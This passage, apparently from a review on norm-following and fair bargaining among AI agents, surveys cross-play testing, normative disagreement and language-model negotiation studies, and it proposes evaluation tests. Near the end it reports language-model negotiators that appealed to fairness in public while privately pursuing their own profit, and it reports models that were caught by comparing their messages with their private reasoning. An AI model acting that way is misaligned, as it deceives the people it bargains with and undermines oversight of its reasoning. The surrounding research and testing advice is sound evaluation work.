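Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can be bad, since slavery was once appropriate by the standards of societies that practised it. They also cite a 2017 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues that found women volunteer for, and are asked to do, more than their share of necessary work that brings little reward. An agent that assigned tasks in whatever way co-workers found acceptable would keep giving women more of this work, and since nobody objected, it would have no sanctions to learn from.

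In the 2025 paper, communities may shape the norms of their AI systems while respecting "broader societal constraints". Those constraints have to come from outside the community's own norms. The wider society's norms may supply them in some cases, but those norms didn't protect enslaved people where the wider society approved of slavery.

Another problem with learning from sanctions is that some people sanction more than others. According to the appendix of Vinitsky and colleagues' paper, training gives the punished encounters the same total weight as the unpunished ones. The classifier therefore learns to mark a behaviour as disapproved if agents punish it more often than average, even if they rarely punish it. Suppose only two of the sixteen agents punish anything, and they attack everyone they see planting green. A green planter is then punished in about 13% of its encounters. If red planters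 are equally common and never punished, the average is about 7%, so the classifier marks green as disapproved. All sixteen agents would then get a bonus for punishing green, although fourteen of them had no objection to it.

Counting each person's view once would reduce the influence of persistent punishers, but it would not help a minority that everyone else wants to punish. *Building AI for the democratic matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, Knight First Amendment Institute) offers another approach. It borrows Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who asks what deserves blame, which may differ from what people actually blame. In one example, a local official urges an AI agent that chooses a shop's suppliers to drop one of them, either because the supplier has unfair labour practices or because it opposes the official's re-election.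 An agent that only predicted sanctions might drop the supplier in both cases, whereas an impartial spectator would treat them differently.

The agent would work out what deserves blame by looking to institutions such as courts and legislatures, whose role is to settle unclear cases. Hadfield and colleagues want these institutions to be neutral, clear and stable, which makes them harder for one powerful person to capture. But in their theory, these features matter because they keep a social order stable, and a stable order can be unjust. When they describe a democratic order, they add a commitment to the equal worth and dignity of all. Most of the moral justification comes from this commitment, which doesn't follow from the theory of sanctions.

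This matters even more because they also want AI agents to help punish violators, for example by refusing to do business with them. That would preserve people's incentives to obey the law as machines replace human trading partners. But if the agents misread a norm, thousands of them could make the same mistake at once, and the person they shunned would have few trading partners left. It would be safer to let an agent comply with a norm on modest evidence, but to require a ruling from a recognised authority before it punishes anyone.

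### Old norms, disputed norms and no norm at all

Norms also change, and an agent may be slow to detect this. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and robots that act on those ideas could perpetuate them.

Continual learning, the obvious remedy, failed in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues. They had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's gains soon faded. One possible reason is that once everyone complies with a norm, nobody gets punished, and the agent can no longer tell a well-kept rule from behaviour that nobody cares about. In NormGym, at least one of the other agents always breaks the norm, so the newcomer has something to observe. A system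 that stays in use for years could ask people from time to time whether a norm still holds.

The principle that each community should shape its own systems works for groups that disagree as long as they stay apart. If one population plays B and another plays S, their members get nothing when they meet. An agent that can switch between norms avoids this, but somebody still has to decide which group's norm applies. Observing people may not reveal a compromise because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, they usually mention only their first choice. An agent that hears "always B" from half its contacts and "always S" from the rest may never learn that both groups would accept a fair coin flip. A simulated negotiation can find this compromise because it includes second choices, so the contractualist proposal is stronger here than imitation.

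Contractualism is also stronger when no norm exists yet. A norm-following agent can only extend the nearest precedent, and several may seem equally near. An authority can issue a ruling, but often only after the first decisions have done harm. Contractualism gives an immediate answer, but the quality of that answer depends on how well the system knows the interests of the people affected. People affected by a new technology may not yet know their own interests. In that case, a temporary rule with a fixed date for consultation would be better than a confident simulation.

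The case for following norms is strongest when it matters little which rule a group has, as with the shape of a queue, because nearly all the benefit comes from everyone following the same rule and fairness hardly matters. Some norms also decide who gets more, as in a population that always plays B. A single agent still can't improve matters by refusing to follow such a norm, but the platform's operator can change it for everyone at once, for example by introducing a shared coin, and so has much less excuse for leaving an unfair norm in place.

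## Test the trained agents, also with partners built to other standards

Two companies can each train a pair of agents that does perfectly in the Bach and Stravinsky game. One pair maximises the total payoff and reaches (4, 1), while the other maximises the lower payoff and reaches (2, 2). If agent 1 from the first pair plays with agent 2 from the second, both get nothing in every round, even though neither company has made a programming error and each could defend its welfare function in public.

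Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It stays hidden in self-play, which tests agents with the partners they trained with, but cross-play can reveal it by testing them with partners trained separately.

### Where self-play and cross-play part

Stastny and colleagues used four games, and it is clear what cooperation means in only two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Both therefore do best when they leave each other's coins alone.

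The unclear games were the repeated Bach and Stravinsky game and an asymmetric coin game. In the coin game, the agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. Always doing so gives the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more. An agent can also take a "disagreement coin" alone if the coin matches its colour. A designer who cares about equality would let the agent that benefits less sometimes take a disagreement coin, while a designer who cares only about the total would not.

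The researchers trained two kinds of learner. The first, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), has no explicit welfare function, and each agent tries to raise its own reward while accounting for how its update will affect its partner's next update. The second is a form of tit-for-tat that starts from a welfare function. It learns one policy that maximises this function and another that minimises the partner's reward, and it switches to the punishing policy for a while when the partner seems to defect. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, and others maximised the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

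The score had to be neutral between the two standards, so it calculates what fraction of the way the agents got from failure to the best possible value of each welfare function on a list, and keeps the highest fraction. With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions on the list, (4, 1) scores 1 in the running example because it has the highest total, and (2, 2) scores 1 because it has the highest minimum. A failure to coordinate scores 0. The fair coin, (3, 1.5), scores only 0.9 because its total is 4.5 out of a possible 5. It would score 1 if the Nash product were on the list, so someone still has to decide which standards count as success.

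In the two clear games, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two, scores fell slightly in cross-play when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The next table gives the tit-for-tat agents' cross-play scores in the asymmetric coin game. The last row and column show scores for an adaptable agent, explained below.

| First agent's standard | Partner: total | Partner: total minus inequality | Partner: accepts either |
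|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total minus inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The scores of 0.12 and 0.92 come from the same two standards with the roles swapped. The likely reason is that an agent built to maximize the total treats its partner's occasional taking of a disagreement coin as defection and punishes it. When that agent is the one that benefits less, it never takes such coins, so there is nothing to punish. Averaging the two scores would give 0.52 and hide both the failure and the success.

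LOLA agents failed to coordinate with each other even though nobody had given them different standards, because separate runs of the same code settled on different outcomes in the Bach and Stravinsky game. Some tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the total payoff learned (2, 2) instead of (4, 1), and the researchers discarded them. A company that checked only whether its agents coordinated in self-play would have kept them.

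### An agent that can change its norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent works as follows:

1. It picks a function from its set and plays accordingly.
2. When its partner does something unexpected, it checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function.
3. If so, it picks again from its own set and does not punish.
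4. If the partner is really defecting, it punishes as before.

Suppose agent 1 accepts only the utilitarian function and agent 2 accepts either. Agent 2 starts with the egalitarian function and plays S. It sees agent 1 play B, infers that its partner is utilitarian and picks a function again at random. If both functions are equally likely at every pick, including the first, the agents lose one round on average before they match. The same is true if both agents are adaptable. The random choice matters in that case because two agents that always switched to each other's function would keep swapping B and S and never match.

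In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric coin game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the partner became adaptable, and to 0.91 when the first agent did.

These conditions were favourable because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers wrote the short list of functions by hand. A partner whose standard is not on the list may still look like a defector. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the example of one side that considers the Nash solution fair and another that prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the agents receive (4, 1.4) when both play B, the Nash solution is always to play B, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to play it five eighths of the time. Agents that each insisted on their own solution would choose different actions in three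 rounds out of eight and average 2.5 and 0.875, which is worse for both than either solution.

Baumann therefore asks for agents that fail gracefully. Punishment should be proportionate to the offence, and an agent should keep whatever cooperation it can when full agreement is impossible. If an agent responds to one unexpected move by punishing forever, a disagreement about three rounds in eight leads to the loss of all eight.

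### Why owners may still choose stubborn agents

An adaptable agent gives way to a partner that will not. In the running example, each owner can deploy an agent that accepts either outcome or one that accepts only the owner's favourite. If two adaptable agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome, the average payoffs, ignoring the first few rounds, are:

| | Agent 2 accepts either | Agent 2 accepts only S |
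|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 accepts only B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does better with a stubborn agent when the other owner's agent is adaptable, and with an adaptable agent when the other's is stubborn. The owners now have their own bargaining problem, with two equilibria, and they disagree about which is better.

Stastny and colleagues prove that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the pair that reaches (4, 1) and the pair that reaches (2, 2) are both in equilibrium, and take agent 1 from the first pair and agent 2 from the second. If this agent 1 got more than 2, the agent 1 in the second pair could gain by copying it, so that pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 cannot get more than 1. The mixed pair can average at most (2, 1), which is two thirds of what each would average if a fair coin chose between the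 two outcomes. An agent that does better than this with partners of both kinds must give up its equilibrium policy, which lets some other partner exploit it.

No training method removes this trade-off, but the agents' owners can avoid it by agreeing on a welfare function before deployment. If they cannot, a tester should report separately how often an agent fails to reach agreement and how much it concedes to a stubborn partner, because improving one figure tends to worsen the other.

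### Language models as negotiators

The 2021 agents were small networks that could not talk to each other. Language models can describe their goals in words, and researchers have tested them in cross-play for some time. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) reported head-to-head results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, listing payoffs in completed deals separately from agreement rates.

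More recent results show that agents from different developers do not always do worse together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models buy resources from a shared pool for private projects. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then ordered at the same time. If they ordered more than the pool held, both got nothing. The table shows the results for two of the models when their goals conflicted most.

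| Pair | Share of the best joint reward | Rounds lost by ordering too much | Rounds that reached the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| One of each | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |

The mixed pair earned more mainly because it wasted fewer rounds. It did not reach the joint optimum more often than two copies of GPT-5 mini, so which pair ranks higher depends on the measure. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, a strong model paired with a weaker one usually did worse than two copies of the strong model.

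This does not contradict Stastny and colleagues, because these models could talk and had not been trained to insist on different welfare functions. Under strong conflict, they achieved an average of 63.2% of the best joint reward with messages and 18.0% without. They still had trouble agreeing on a plan, although each could find the best one when it had all the information. Yao and colleagues identified equal splitting of resources as one of the failures. Giving each agent half of the wood and half of the stone may leave both unable to finish a project, even if the split seems fair.

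Agreement also depends heavily on the situation. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model drivers reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, and pairs with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive drivers. In the supply-chain study described next, nearly every pair agreed.

### A seller's weakness that looks like a buyer's strength

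Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of a delivery. Only the buyer knew how high demand would be. In the main self-play experiment, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. These figures don't measure how the gains were divided, which varied by developer. Buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

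In self-play, the same model plays both buyer and seller, so a high share for the buyer could come from either a strong buyer or a weak seller. Liang and Xu separated these explanations by taking the strongest model from each of three companies and pairing it with the other two.

| Model | Share as buyer, against itself | Share as buyer, against the others | Share as seller, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
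| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | about 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max appears to be a very strong buyer in self-play. Against other models, however, it did less well as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro and was easily the weakest seller. The 91% from self-play would therefore be a poor reason for a firm to choose it as a buyer.

The division also responded to bargaining power, though less than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's predicted share of the gains was about 13%, but the models gave it 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, the predicted share was about 91%, but the buyer received 71%. Lu and Stancsics found a similar tendency towards equal shares among their students. The exact shares will probably change with newer models, and Liang and Xu expect to have to measure them again, but the problem with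 self-play will remain.

### Harm that shows up on the other side

A high agreement rate is good only when there is something to gain from agreeing. In Liang and Xu's self-play experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The strongest tier never accepted such a contract. Most of the bad contracts came from two older models that do not reason before answering, so an automatic check of each side's profit is an easy precaution when a system uses such models.

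Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) included this test in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models bargained over the prices of 600 products, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every model, in a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a private limit price. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

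OpenAI's o3 did best by the usual measures. Where both sides could gain, it took 47% of the gains as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and it closed at least 95% of its deals in either role. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it still had the lowest deal rate, 86%, as well as the lowest share of the gains, 24%.

o3 looked different in the cases with nothing to gain. As a buyer it almost never broke its own limit, but GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 23 of 200 negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 19. When o3 faced itself, no seller sold at a loss. A test that recorded only o3's own mistakes, or that used only self-play, would have missed this. The buyer's owner may be pleased with the result, but a marketplace operator should consider it a fault because the operator has to keep both sides coming back.

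Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller models, and each training method improved one measure while worsening another. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate but lowered the share somewhat, because the reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

### Equal totals, different conduct

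Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and machines in the same trading game. The 216 people played in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour and valued most colours differently from the other players, so everyone could gain by trading. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with language models from 2024 and with Bayesian agents, programs that use accepted and refused trades to estimate how much the other players value their chips.

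In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%, so GPT-4o could replace the people if the total were all that mattered. The Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80% across all versions.

They negotiated quite differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused. Qian and colleagues conclude that testers should measure how agents negotiate and whether this suits the people they represent, as well as what the agents earn.

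An even exchange of chips is not always an even division of gains, so the evidence on fairness needs some care. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green chip, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. People could see the number of chips but not each other's gains, so they may have been using the only standard of fairness available to them.

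Every group in the study also consisted of one kind of player. A model that concedes a lot to copies of itself gets much of it back, since they concede too. With a harder bargainer, it would probably lose what it concedes, but the experiment did not test this.

Tests with people can reveal such problems. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 129 participants negotiated with five trained agents. Two of the agents were highly competitive, one aimed at the group's total, one aimed at equality, and one had learned in simple self-play. People failed to reach agreement in 1 of 483 games with each other and in 21 of 547 games with the agents.

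*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cheaper method, pairing a model with recorded human choices. Two players each decide, without communicating, who should get every disk on a board, and both are penalized for each disk they disagree about. The recordings can show whether a model's choices fit what people expect, but not whether people would lose patience with it.

### Two systems and no single winner

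Suppose a company is choosing between two systems to play agent 1 in the Bach and Stravinsky game. System X always plays B. System Y adapts to its partner, and its agreements are split evenly between B and S. Both play many rounds with partners from their own training and with unfamiliar ones. The agreement rates in the table are invented, and the other figures follow from them.

| | Agreement rate | Average payoffs | Total | Worst-off | Gap | Total per agreement |
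|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, familiar partners | 100% | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Y, familiar partners | 90% | 2.7, 1.35 | 4.05 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| X, unfamiliar partners | 30% | 1.2, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Y, unfamiliar partners | 80% | 2.4, 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

With familiar partners, X reaches agreement more often and has the higher total payoff, while Y has the higher worst-off payoff and the smaller gap. With unfamiliar partners, Y does better on agreement, total and worst-off payoff. X then has the smaller gap, but only because it fails so often that neither side gets much. X also has the higher total per agreement in both tests, so reporting only completed deals would make X look better even though it fails 70% of the time.

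Merging the columns into one score would hide all of this. Zhao and colleagues give an example from evolutionary algorithms in which one result has errors of 0.73 for each of two parties and another has errors of 0.14 and 1.36. The averages, 0.73 and 0.75, are nearly equal. Their Nash-product score is meant to rank the balanced result higher. To compute it, they subtract each error from a constant, so that the numbers are positive, and then multiply them. They write that the constant does not affect comparisons.

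The choice of constant can change which result scores higher, as another of the paper's examples shows. One result has errors of 5.18 and 1.78, and the other has errors of 5.42 and 0.40. Each score is the product of the differences between the constant and the two errors, before any further penalties. With a constant of 6, the first result scores higher, at about 3.5 to 3.2. With a constant of 10, the second scores higher, at about 44.0 to 39.6. The constant acts as a disagreement point, so whoever sets it can decide the winner. If an organisation needs a single score, it should fix the formula and its constants before seeing the results and still publish the separate measures.

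### What to test, and what each test can expose

For each of the following tests, the designer should name the partners and report the agreement rate, total, worst-off payoff and gap. The partners need naming because a result with one does little to predict the result with another.

1. Train the agent several times from different random starts and pair the results. If they fail together, they rely on a convention that arose by accident in one training run, as the LOLA agents did.
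2. Build partners to each standard that another developer could reasonably defend, and play them in both roles. This exposes normative disagreement, as well as agents that mistake it for defection. Keep some kinds of partner for the final test, or the developers may fit the agent to the ones they know.
3. Add partners that never give way and partners that give way too easily. The first kind shows whether others can exploit the agent, and the second whether the agent exploits others. Count losses on both sides.
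4. Let people play, without a script. People may refuse divisions that every trained partner accepts, or take advantage of an agent that concedes too much.
5. Change the units of one agent's rewards, retrain, and see whether the division moves. If it does, the result depends on an arbitrary scale. The measures need the same check. If agent 2's payoffs in the table above were ten times larger, Y would have the higher total even with familiar partners, at 16.2 against 14.
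6. Change what each side gets if talks fail, and include cases in which no deal can benefit both. An agent that ignores its outside option will accept too little, and one trained mainly to close deals will agree when it should leave. If the target is the Nash solution, raising agent 1's outside option from 0 to 2 should also move the division from a fair coin to (4, 1).
7. Ask the people affected to judge the results. Show some of them only the payoffs and others the whole negotiation. If the second group is much less satisfied, the fault lies in the agent's conduct, such as pressure, threats or deception.

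The last test matters most for agents that talk. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and it flagged agents that appealed to fairness in public while privately pursuing their own profit. Payoffs alone would not show this. A model can search thousands of transcripts for such cases, but people should judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, since models' judgements of fairness often differ from people's.

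Rare faults take many trials to find. If an agent makes no loss-making deals in 300 independent negotiations, the designer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At a thousand negotiations a day, that could still mean up to ten bad deals. The designer also has to repeat the tests when another company updates its agent, because the update can cause failures even if the designer's own agent stays the same.
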